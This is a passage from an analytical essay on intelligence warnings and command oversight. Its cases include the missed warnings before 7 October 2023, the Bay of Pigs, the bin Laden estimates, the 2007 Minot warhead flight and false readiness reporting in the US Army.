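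Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no challenger, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. Together, they suggest that an agency should prefer a real dissenter when it has one and appoint a devil's advocate when it doesn't. But people in these experiments could disagree without risking a promotion. In an army, where dissent can carry that risk, commanders may hear certain arguments only if they assign someone to make them.

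### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters from Gaza broke into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack, which officers called "Jericho Wall". According to the Israeli military's inquiry, as reported by DW, Hamas began discussing a large attack after the 2014 war, and Yahya Sinwar developed most of the plan after becoming the group's leader in Gaza in 2017.

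Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned senior intelligence officers that Hamas had practised the plan and could carry it out when ordered. A lieutenant colonel had replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Border sentries, most of them young women doing their national service, reported people examining the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. A senior commander threatened to court-martial one sentry if she kept talking about such "nonsense".

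The devil's advocate unit, by then one civilian and a few reservists, also objected. Its head later wrote that he had told colleagues Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because it felt threatened by Israel's progress towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and by signs that the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. According to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he circulated notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual strategy meeting on the 26th, and repeated his case the next day in front of the head of military intelligence.

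In a letter written eight weeks after the attack, which Channel 12 obtained, he said that both notes were "widely distributed among all decision-makers" in the army and the government. No published inquiry seems to have confirmed his account, and the letter doesn't establish who read the notes. He apparently didn't foresee an invasion either. The headline of another Channel 12 report, which Hanauer and Connell cite, quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts".

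### Why the accepted view held

Most Israeli leaders believed that Hamas was too weak for a large attack and that permits to work in Israel and money from the Gulf had given it too much to lose. Officers used each belief to explain away evidence against the other. They dismissed the Jericho Wall plan because they thought Hamas couldn't carry it out, and dismissed Hamas's drills as a show because they thought it didn't want a war.

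Because of this belief, Israel also collected less of the evidence that might have disproved it. Leaders thought Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank were more dangerous, so they moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. Unit 8200 stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios because its officers considered this a waste of effort. Hamas used such radios to coordinate the attack.

The devil's advocate and the sergeant each had part of the answer. The passages that The Times of Israel quotes from the letter explain why Hamas might want a confrontation soon, but don't mention the plan or the drills, which the sergeant knew about. If one paper had made both arguments, readers could no longer have dismissed Hamas's motives by assuming it was weak, or its abilities by assuming it was cautious.

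Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, could have acted on such a paper. But according to Ynetnews, he first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks after the war began, even though he had once headed military intelligence.

*The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reconstructs what Halevi did that night. At 3:20 a.m. an aide called to say that Hamas fighters had activated Israeli SIM cards, but that intelligence officials were "unanimous" that Hamas was following its normal routine. Halevi wrote himself a note that began "Do not think this is nothing." He thought of attacks by sea and through a tunnel, and ordered modest reinforcements against both, but did not think of a mass invasion. He was acting as his own devil's advocate, but had not seen the most important document.

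Halevi also told Aman to re-examine its information on the assumption that Hamas might want a war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior leader about Gaza. Hamas attacked about three hours later. Commanders had kept preparations quiet, partly so that Hamas would not realise Israel was tracking the SIM cards. The Agranat Commission had warned against this way of thinking after the 1973 war, writing that the existence of sources was "not an end in itself".

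In November 2025 a panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reported on 25 of the military's inquiries after interviewing 80 officials. It found that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. Ynetnews' *Between accountability and absurdity* reported that the army had published only a small part of the findings and had not adopted a proposal for a separate inquiry into Jericho Wall. The new chief of staff later ordered that inquiry. Its leader, Roni Numa, criticised units that had hoped to replace Arabic-speaking listeners with speech-to-text software, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

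In September 2026 the army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). The officer argues that he is being blamed for much broader failures, according to court files described in *'Targeted killing'* (Ganot, 2026). He has a point, because one officer in Gaza could not have sustained the same belief across the army, the government and the domestic security service. His dismissal may still be justified, because he is still responsible for his own mistakes.

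Nobody independent of the army and the government has yet examined the whole chain. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack. Halevi has called for one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*. Until a commission reports, the public won't know whether anybody answered the devil's advocate's notes.

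### What a challenger needs

A challenger needs access to raw reports, because an argument about an enemy's motives is easy to dismiss without evidence that the enemy is preparing to act. Shryock was right that people who read everything tend to absorb the accepted view. A challenger could avoid this by writing down how that view might be wrong before searching the files for evidence against it.

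The challenge must also reach someone who can act on it. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli warship whose anti-missile system was switched off. The devil's advocate had argued that Hezbollah possessed Iranian missiles of this kind, but naval intelligence denied it, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*. The warning could help the crew only if it changed the captain's orders. These two cases don't show how often the unit is right, because the public is much more likely to hear about an ignored warning that came true than about a false alarm.

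Sending a paper to every decision-maker can leave each assuming that someone else will deal with it. The official responsible for the original judgment should therefore have to answer in writing by a fixed date, saying which of the challenger's points are wrong and what evidence would change their mind. Such a rule is practical, since Team A and Team B had to comment on each other's work. But the example of Pipes's team shows that it can't make people argue in good faith.

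Deciding when the challenge should come is harder. Some of the managers consulted in 1974 wanted it before anyone had written a draft, and others preferred to have a draft to attack. Under General Wilson's plan, the advocate would work alongside the drafters from start to finish, so no one would have to choose between the two. A challenge that begins as late as 3:30 on the morning of an attack leaves the challenger no time to search the files and commanders little time to move troops.

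### Does a standing unit become a ritual?

Objections from a permanent challenge unit can become a ritual. Colleagues expect them, thank the unit and carry on as before, and leaders can point to the unit to say that they considered other views. Colby's staff noticed that managers most readily accepted the forms of challenge least likely to have any real effect. Israel's unit was almost 50 years old in 2023. Its staff of one civilian and a few reservists suggests that Aman no longer expected much from it. Hanauer and Connell doubt that even a larger unit would have persuaded leaders so sure of themselves.

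Part of the answer is to let the unit agree. Suppose the accepted view is wrong on 5 of every 100 questions. If the unit objects to all 100, an objection tells the reader nothing, because the chance that the view is wrong is still 5%. If it objects to only 20, including 4 of the 5 mistakes, an objection raises the chance to

4 ÷ 20 = 20%.

The unit's silence is then informative too, since only 1 of the 80 judgments it doesn't object to is wrong. But four out of five of its objections are still mistaken, and officials will complain that it raises too many false alarms.

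A minister can still reasonably act on one of those objections. Suppose a surprise attack would kill 100 people, and extra patrols would save 50 of them. If an objection raises the minister's estimate of the chance of attack from 5% to 20%, the average number of lives the patrols would save rises from 2.5 to 10. The minister might well order the patrols for that larger number, even while believing that an attack is unlikely. This also answers the official who asked in 1974 what policymakers could do with a view that the agencies did not share.

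The unit can also avoid play-acting by looking for people who sincerely disagree. Wilson wanted his devil's advocate to collect other dissenters' views as well as argue against the draft. This would combine the protection of an official role with the sincerity that made dissent more effective in Nemeth's experiments. A junior analyst whose superior has called a warning imaginary could take it to the unit, which would check the evidence and demand an answer under its own name. Israel's unit could have started its search for dissenters in September 2023 with the sergeant in Unit 8200.

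## How the decision-maker can test what arrives

A president with no firsthand knowledge of a paper's subject can still learn a good deal about the paper by questioning the people behind it. A good first question is what would change their judgment. An analyst who can name a photograph or an event that would change it has considered being wrong, and the president then knows what to watch for. The CIA analysts who explained away the wall that contradicted Curveball's story would have found this question hard to answer.

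Asking for a paper's weakest source may turn up one that hardly matters, because most papers have a source like that. The decision-maker learns more by asking which source would change the conclusion if it proved false, and then what is wrong with that source. When Colin Powell was reviewing the claim about mobile weapons plants, those questions could have led him to Curveball.

The people who can answer such questions often work several levels down. In the earlier example, where each of five links passes on an accurate account 95% of the time, talking to a specialist after the second link instead of waiting for the fifth raises the chance of hearing an accurate account from 77% to 90%. But a junior specialist may soften an answer while a superior is listening, and a leader who keeps asking until somebody agrees learns nothing. "What did the summary leave out?" is a fairly safe question because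 it doesn't reveal which answer the leader wants.

Dissenters are also worth hearing in person. President Bush's summary on Iraq mentioned the dissent about the aluminium tubes, but a specialist could have measured the tubes in front of him and shown him within minutes how poorly they suited a centrifuge.

When everyone in the room helped make the plan, the decision-maker needs an assessment from people who lose nothing if the plan is cancelled.

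### The Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land a force of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. The officials who designed the plan were also its main judges. At a CIA briefing on 30 January, they rated the chance of holding the landing area long enough as "very high", according to a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation.

The next day, officers working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, received a separate briefing. All the information about the exile force in the Chiefs' evaluation for the defence secretary came from that briefing, and the Chiefs warned that their view of the force's fighting ability was based on "second and third hand reports". They urged that officers from the three services evaluate the force themselves.

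Even so, the Chiefs had found serious problems. The troops had no training in landing from the sea, and the supply plan would fail against "moderate, determined resistance". At that stage the plan called for 826 ground troops, while Cuba had an army of 32,000 and at least 200,000 militia. Without a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. The Chiefs still concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

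General David Gray, who led the evaluation, later said that "fair" had meant a chance of about 30%. The Chiefs' memorandum gave no odds, and nobody told President Kennedy the figure. A reader could take "fair" to mean either "quite good" or "not hopeless". Sherman Kent had run into the same problem with "serious possibility" ten years before.

A number would have helped, but Kennedy also needed to know what had to happen for the plan to succeed, and who expected it to happen. The Chiefs said success depended on an uprising or reinforcements. Kent's estimates board had written to the CIA's director on 27 January that Castro's position was likely to grow stronger, and had disputed that Cubans were eager to rise. The board did not know about the invasion plan. But *Anti-Castro Resistance in Cuba*, a secret paper of 16 March 1961, estimated that 25% of Cubans would actively support a well-armed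 force that got ashore. Somebody could have asked Kent's board to comment on that figure without revealing that a landing was planned.

By then the planners were changing the landing site. The Chiefs had evaluated a landing near the town of Trinidad, where the exiles could retreat into rugged country and join guerrillas. The new site, the Bay of Pigs, was surrounded by swamp. Yet according to a CIA study of the agency's own inquiry, the White House still believed that the force could escape into the countryside if it lost. The Chiefs had compared alternative sites, but investigators later asked whether they had ever acted on the final plan. According to a *Memorandum for the Record* in the Foreign Relations of the United States series, the reply was that Gray had advised them of the change.

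The Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April 1961 and surrendered two days later. The Cuba Study Group (1961), which investigated for President Kennedy, found that the immediate cause was a shortage of ammunition, partly because the troops had fired too much of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned about supplies in February. They had less stake in the plan than the CIA did, but they had taken their facts from the planners, so their assessment was less independent than it looked. A president who receives a favourable review should ask where the reviewers got their information and which version of the plan they reviewed.

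### Combining the bin Laden estimates

Fifty years later, President Obama received many numbers but found them little help. US intelligence had followed a man suspected of being Osama bin Laden's former courier to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Bin Laden might be living there, but so might another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, compared published accounts of what Obama's advisers told him in the spring of 2011 about whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%, and most people put it at about 80%. The lowest figure, reported as 30% or 40%, came from a red team ordered to question the evidence. The Washington Post, as quoted by emptywheel (2011), reported that Michael Leiter,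 the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, also put the chance at about 40%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have combined them. If four estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally credible, the answer is their average:

(0.40 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.69.

To see why, imagine two urns, one with 40 red marbles out of 100 and the other with 80. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one. Anyone who bets as if the chance were 50% is treating the first urn as the likelier pick without reason. Similarly, a president who finds two estimates equally credible but leans towards the lower one contradicts himself. He may fear a failed raid, but he should account for that when judging how bad failure would be, because his fear is not evidence about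 where bin Laden lives.

Estimates that deserve more trust should count for more. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the red team's figure because its members were told to be sceptical. Counting it as half an estimate raises the average to 73%. But they also suspect that the CIA team leader had become attached to the evidence. Halving the weight of the leader's 95% as well brings the average back to 69%, so a president who discounts only the red team's figure will end up too confident.

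Averaging works here because the advisers had seen the same evidence. Morell said they were "all looking at the same things" and differed because of their past experience. His own experience with the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons had made him cautious about partial evidence.

If the advisers had seen different evidence, the average could have been much too cautious. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by giving a war a 5% chance. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%. But if the two discoveries are independent signs of war, the first raises the odds about 8.1 times and the second about 12.7 times, so the combined odds are

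(5 ÷ 95) × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4 to 1,

or about 84%. Before averaging anything, a decision-maker should therefore ask whether the advisers have all read the same files.

### When the spread matters

Suppose Obama had only two choices, to raid the compound or do nothing. The raid is worth ordering if the chance that bin Laden is there, *p*, is higher than

cost of raiding the wrong house ÷ (that cost + benefit of finding him).

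If raiding the wrong house would be half as bad as finding bin Laden would be good, the threshold for a raid is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%. Every estimate from 40% to 95% then favours a raid, and arguing further about the percentages would waste time. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the adviser who says 40% would choose differently from the rest. Obama then has a reason to find out why they disagree, if he can learn more before he has to decide. If he can't, the average estimate of 69% still favours the raid.

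Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts state how far an estimate might move if the decision-maker waits. Their invented examples all start with a 70% chance that bin Laden is in a suspected house. In one, analysts have exhausted their sources, and in a month the estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. If the president would order a raid at any estimate above 50%, none of these would change the decision, so there is no point in waiting. In another, waiting brings a 35% chance of learning for certain that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of learning that he isn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Waiting would prevent a raid on the wrong house 15 times in 100. The president can weigh that against the danger that bin Laden will notice the surveillance and leave.

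This is more useful than "moderate confidence", because a president can't tell from that phrase whether another month would help. It also lets him check the analysts' logic, because the possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must average the current 70%. If analysts expect the figure to rise, they should already have raised it.

By most accounts, Obama concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" in a television interview quoted by WUSF (2014). Friedman and Zeckhauser think he gave the low estimates too much weight, or fell back on 50% as people often do when a question seems complicated. But the economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks Obama's further comments make it clear that he was not estimating the odds at 50%. On Kay's account, Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden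 was there.

Kay's reading seems the more natural one for a remark made in a meeting. But it doesn't make 50% a good estimate, and a president who took that figure literally could make the wrong decision on a question with a higher threshold. Obama ordered the raid, so his threshold was evidently low enough for either 50% or 69% to justify it. Bin Laden's presence in the house doesn't show that the 95% estimate was the best one, since an event with a 60% chance also happens more often than not.

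Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to combine their estimates and give the president one number. That would have spared Obama some confusion, but if he had heard only the number, he would have lost the reasoning behind it. Morell based his 60% on his experience of Iraq, and Obama could judge for himself whether the comparison was fair. Obama could have had a clear estimate and the reasoning if he had received a combined figure and the two advisers whose estimates were furthest apart had explained them in person.

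### What leaders reward

These questions don't work if people are afraid to answer them. On 22 June 2025 US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and within hours President Trump announced that the attack had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Just Security pointed out that no intelligence agency had yet issued a formal assessment. After that, any agency that found less than total destruction would be contradicting the president.

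The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) soon estimated that the US strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than six months, according to the Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests* (2025). The estimate appeared in a five-page preliminary report, which somebody leaked.

The White House's reply, *CNN Spews Fake News Based on Leaked Low-Confidence Intel* (2025), fairly pointed out that the DIA had low confidence in its report, had used intelligence from one day after the strikes and had not coordinated with other agencies. A DIA official agreed that the report was "not a final conclusion" and said that nobody had been able to examine the sites themselves, according to Nextgov's *US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025). The White House also quoted Israel's atomic energy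 commission, which believed the attacks had set Iran back by many years.

These were good reasons to wait for a better assessment, but they were not evidence that the programme was gone. The White House argued that everyone knows what happens when fourteen 30,000-pound bombs hit their targets. That argument relied on what the aircraft had dropped, while the DIA was trying to find out what the bombs had done underground. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported "extremely severe damage" but left the full assessment to the intelligence agencies.

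Two months later Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, as Toropin, Jalonick and Price (2025) reported in *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran*. The Pentagon declined to say whether or why Kruse had been forced out, according to ABC News' *DIA chief who oversaw initial Iran bombing assessment steps down* (2025). Senator Mark Warner (2025), in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner*, accused the administration of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test". *Missing Intelligence*, from the London think tank RUSI, judged that the contradiction had apparently mattered more than the leak.

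Outsiders can't establish the motive, and a defence secretary may have good reasons to replace an agency head. But the effect on other officers depends on what they think the motive was, and without an explanation they will probably draw the same conclusion as RUSI. Some evidence suggests that they did. After the mistaken strike on the school in Minab the following year, the Pentagon did not ask the DIA for its usual full review. One of Cohen's sources said senior leaders wanted to avoid repeating the previous year's row. A US official said instead that a separate investigation was meant to replace the review.

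A leader who punishes bad news also makes good news less believable. Suppose half of all strikes succeed, and an honest agency reports success after 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. When it reports success, it is right 90% of the time. Now suppose its officers become nervous and report success after half of the failures:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

The same report is now right only 64% of the time, although the agency is no worse at recognising success. The leader may not notice, because the reports have become more pleasant to read.

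Promotions can have the same effect. Caine had impressed Trump years earlier by telling him that Islamic State could be defeated much faster than others expected, and Trump later made him his top military adviser. Although Caine was not a political loyalist and later warned Trump about the dangers of a war with Iran, ambitious officers could see that the president had remembered an optimistic forecast.

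### Sound work, set aside

A leader can also receive good answers and act against them. On 11 February 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, urged Trump to join a major attack on Iran. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times account republished by The Irish Times, reports that US analysts divided Netanyahu's case into four parts overnight. They judged that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple the country's ability to threaten its neighbours. They thought the other two parts, a popular uprising and a new secular government, were detached from reality. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told Trump that the plans for regime change were "farcical".

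Within a day, Trump therefore had an assessment from people with no stake in Netanyahu's plan. He also heard dissent in person. Vice-President JD Vance warned him of regional chaos and heavy casualties, and told him at the last meeting, on 26 February, "You know I think this is a bad idea". Caine warned that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, gave Trump a similar warning days before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). She added that killing the supreme leader could produce an even harder-line government.

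Trump ordered the attack, which began on 28 February and killed Iran's supreme leader. Six months later, the supreme leader's son led the country and Iranian forces were still attacking ships in the strait.

The questioning had weaknesses. Two senior intelligence officials explained the analysis before Trump arrived, and Ratcliffe gave him a summary. Caine listed risks but wouldn't say whether the war was a good idea, because he thought that wasn't his role. When Caine mentioned both a danger and a strength, Trump seemed to think the strength cancelled out the danger. The White House kept Gabbard and the treasury and energy secretaries out of the final meeting to prevent leaks, although the two secretaries would be largely responsible for dealing with a closed strait.

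In earlier administrations, a committee of senior officials from each department would normally have argued over such a plan first, according to *How the National Security Council typically functions* (Treverton, 2026). Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, quotes Trump on how he handles differences with his advisers: "I convince them all to, let's do it my way."

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that the agencies did their job and that calling the Iran war an intelligence failure shields the president. It blames "permission capture", in which a leader follows whoever makes his preferred course seem easy, despite sound intelligence. Michael Rubin disagrees in the Middle East Forum's *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War*, arguing that the agencies undercounted Iran's missiles by more than 1,000 and may have underestimated their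 range by as much as half.

Rubin inferred his figures from public statements, but he has a point that the other side tends to overlook. The overnight analysis was right to dismiss the prospect of an uprising, but it also judged that American forces could cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. According to RUSI, US assessments during a later ceasefire suggested that Iran could still field up to 70% of its pre-war mobile missile launchers. Trump could fairly say that he went to war for the two aims his analysts had called achievable.

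But the decision also depended on Trump's assumption that Iran would give in before closing the strait, which led him to dismiss that danger. None of these accounts describes an American analyst who told him this, and several people told him the opposite. A better count of missiles would have strengthened the warnings, but he had already dismissed the most important one. The accounts come largely from anonymous officials, who had good reason to want to be remembered as sceptics once the war went badly. Still, the reports of Vance's and Caine's doubts are too detailed, and too consistent with earlier US military planning for a closure of the strait, to dismiss as hindsight.

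Checking the agencies' work cannot make a president follow it, and an elected leader is entitled to take a risk that advisers would not. Just Security proposes that Congress receive a record of what the agencies had assessed before any use of force, including their dissents, the gaps in their evidence and the assumptions behind the administration's plan. In Iran's case, the record would show how many missiles the agencies thought Iran had, and whether anyone besides the president expected Iran to leave the strait open.

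## Checking that orders were understood and carried out

After giving an order, a decision-maker needs to know whether the people carrying it out understood it, and later whether they did what they reported.

Under mission command, orders give a purpose and leave most of the method open. The U.S. Army reasons that subordinates often understand a battle better than headquarters does, and can react faster when a road becomes impassable or the enemy does something unexpected. British forces use the same approach. Suppose the battalion defending the port of Vesk gives one of its companies this order:

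> Occupy Mill Hill by 05:00, so that enemy observers cannot direct artillery onto the bridge while our engineers repair it.

An order might tell a captain to take a hill so that enemy observers can't direct shells onto a bridge. If the observers turn out to be in a church tower, a captain who remembers the purpose will deal with the tower, though the order doesn't mention it. Otherwise, the captain will hold an empty hill while shells hit the bridge. The second of the seven standard questions British officers use in planning is "What have I been told to do and why?"

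General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, said many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. When superiors promise freedom but then prescribe every step, their subordinates wait for instructions.

### Six checks on one order

The captain gives a confirmation brief as soon as she receives the order. She tells the battalion commander in her own words what she has to do, why, and how it fits with other units' tasks. If she mistakenly says she is taking the hill to protect a road, he can correct her right away. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* notes that the brief can also reveal gaps in the commander's plan.

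In a backbrief, a subordinate who has made her plan explains to her commander how she intends to carry out the order. Suppose she plans to leave a hill at 07:00, but the engineers need until noon. The commander never told her how long to stay, so the mistake is partly his.

A rehearsal brings the units together, often around a large model of the ground, to go through the operation in sequence. It might show that the captain's soldiers will cross a field at 04:40 when the battalion's mortars are due to shell it until 04:45. Each plan looks sensible by itself, so separate backbriefs could easily miss the clash. In 1991 the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Types of Rehearsals* warned that backbriefs reveal fewer problems than hands-on rehearsals, yet 38% of task forces at the Army's combat training centres used only backbriefs. The force that tried to rescue the hostages in Tehran in 1980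 never rehearsed the whole operation together.

Before a company leaves, a sergeant inspects its equipment. Having a soldier call headquarters on the radio is a much better test than asking him whether it works, because the call will reveal a flat battery.

At 04:50 the captain reports that she is on Mill Hill, but in the dark she may be on the next hill without knowing it. Headquarters can check by asking which parts of the bridge she can see, because she could not answer correctly from the wrong hill.

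Afterwards the company holds an after-action review, in which everyone discusses what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to change. Two soldiers may mention that they saw movement in the church tower and didn't report it, but they will keep quiet if they expect punishment. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled earlier studies of such debriefs, from inside and outside the armed forces, and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average.

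All this takes time that the captain also needs for planning. By an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates. With 12 hours to go, the battalion should take at most four hours and the company two hours and 40 minutes, which leaves the platoons a little over five hours. A commander who spends eight hours on the order probably leaves subordinates no time to rehearse.

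### The directed telescope

Most of these checks rely on subordinates' descriptions of their own work. A commander who wants another view can send a trusted observer, an arrangement the historian Martin van Creveld called the "directed telescope". Napoleon used his aides this way. Bernard Montgomery sent young liaison officers to the front in 1944 and 1945 and heard their accounts in the evening. Griffin (1991), in *The Directed Telescope*, treats such observers as a traditional part of effective command.

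An observer can answer one urgent question without the report passing through every headquarters, so the answer arrives sooner and no one along the way can soften it. Subordinates may also report more carefully if they know that someone might check in person.

Subordinates may regard an observer sent by their commander as a spy, especially if the commander learns things about them that they haven't heard themselves. A junior officer who visits for an hour can also misread what is happening. Commanders can reduce these problems by forbidding observers to give orders and requiring them, before leaving, to tell the local commander what they will report.

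Modern communications let a distant superior check on subordinates without sending anyone, and then intervene. Abel argued in *Controlling C3* that commanders on the scene act less boldly when they know that someone 6,000 miles away can overrule them. A general who watches a platoon by drone is also tempted to intervene, and probably can't see what the lieutenant sees from the ground.

### Two people for every nuclear weapon

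Under the two-person rule, US forces require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. A guard who knows nothing about warheads therefore can't be the second person for a technician working on one. The rule is mainly meant to stop one person from tampering with a weapon or using it without permission, but a qualified colleague may also catch an honest mistake.

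The second person has to check personally rather than take the first person's word. People must also know when they are handling a nuclear weapon, or at least follow the same procedure when they think they aren't.

### From Minot to Barksdale

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota collected 12 cruise missiles to send to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles were in two groups of six, each on a pylon that fits under the wing of a B-52 bomber. All 12 should have had dummy payloads, but six still had nuclear warheads.

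The trouble began when Minot's munitions squadron replaced one of the planned pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. The change appeared in only one of the two sets of documents the squadron was using. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) says the movement plan showed the change but the daily working documents did not. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) says informal slides showed it but the formal schedule did not. Either way, a crew went to collect a pylon that nobody had prepared.

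Minot stored nuclear and dummy missiles that looked the same from outside together. Airmen had once marked a pylon of dummy missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones around it, but by 2007 they marked it with a sheet of printer paper. To be certain which kind they had, somebody had to shine a torch through a small window in each missile.

The following checks come from the Defense Science Board, the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007) and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). The assumptions draw partly on *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2012), in which Spencer, Ludin and Nelson concluded that everyone had treated the job as routine.

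| Who | Required check | What they did | What they apparently assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage shelter | Examine every missile before other work began | Did not examine the second pylon properly | Both pylons were ready |
| Towing crew | Wait for that check, then verify the payloads | Hitched up during the check and did not verify them | The first crew had checked |
| Munitions control centre | Look up the pylons' status in a database | Did not look | The pylons on the list were the right ones |
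| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Accepted them unchecked | A flight without nuclear weapons needed no check |
| Radar navigator | Check all 12 missiles | Checked one, on the right pylon | The other 11 were the same |
| Aircraft commander | Confirm that the crew had checked every missile, and log it | Did neither | The navigator had done it |

One airman in the shelter had not seen anyone shine a torch into the second pylon's missiles. He asked a colleague whether the pylon was "good to go", and the colleague said yes. A deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon's number was wrong but didn't tell his supervisor, according to Senator Carl Levin's summary at the hearing. Loading then took eight hours because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight*, the crew had trouble attaching the correct pylon, which held the dummies.

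The radar navigator said his training taught him to make only a spot check. Looking at one missile on each pylon would have been enough to find the warheads, because all six missiles on the left pylon had them.

The bomber was parked overnight at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Barksdale on the morning of 30 August and waited there another nine hours. At about 8:30 that evening, some 36 hours after the first missed check, an airman unloading the missiles followed the checklist, although he too expected dummies. He shone a torch through a window in one and saw a warhead.

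Major General Richard Newton told reporters that the incident was isolated and blamed a "lack of attention to detail". The Defense Science Board's account is more convincing because it explains why people from two bases made similar mistakes. The first check in the shelter should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had got used to starting the next job before it was finished. Some airmen thought "verify" didn't require physically looking. The instructions may also have been unclear. The board says the crew chief had to verify the payloads, while Spencer and colleagues say no technical order required this on such a flight and the crew chief had no training with nuclear weapons.

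The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands, though it kept this rule for the warheads of long-range missiles. The board wanted the requirement restored. A crew can tick a box from habit, but it has to look up a serial number to record it, and if it copies the number from the missile, it will notice if the number is wrong.

The board counted four groups that should have verified the payloads before take-off. If each group independently skipped the check one time in ten, all four would skip it once in 10,000 moves. That would rise to once in 16 if each group skipped it half the time because the missiles were supposed to be harmless.

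### False reports without a plot

At Minot, most people failed to look. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes a problem that is harder to detect, in which US Army officers routinely report work that nobody did. Wong and Gerras, both professors at the Army War College, talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and some civilians. Many officers at first denied ever filing a false report, but about 20 minutes later they started to mention "fudging" or "checking the box".

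The Army gave its companies more work than they could do. In a 2002 study, Wong counted 297 days of mandatory training for companies that had 256 training days available. In 2012 the Army's inspector general looked at 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all the training and administrative tasks required as they prepared to deploy. Officers seldom felt able to report that they had fallen short, so they reported full compliance.

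One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times, once under each name. Another gave his platoons their quarterly training on sexual assault by radioing them "Don't touch girls." Other false reports affected the war itself. American commanders rated the readiness of the local forces they worked with low when they arrived and higher as they prepared to leave, regardless of what those forces could do. Some units stopped reporting contact with the enemy because every report required a PowerPoint presentation, so the requirement reduced the information headquarters received from them.

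The people receiving the reports often knew they were unreliable. "Nobody believes the data," said an officer on the Army staff. But the slides showed full compliance and Congress got its answers on time, so no one had much reason to object.

Officers said in their defense that they lied only about pointless requirements, but each officer decides alone what is pointless. Some thought it acceptable to hide an accidental gunshot, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline. One captain changed a distance in a report on a bomb blast so that doctors wouldn't evacuate a lieutenant who might have had a brain injury. He feared that more soldiers would die if the platoon lost its leader. He may have been right, but he took the medical decision away from people who knew more about brain injuries.

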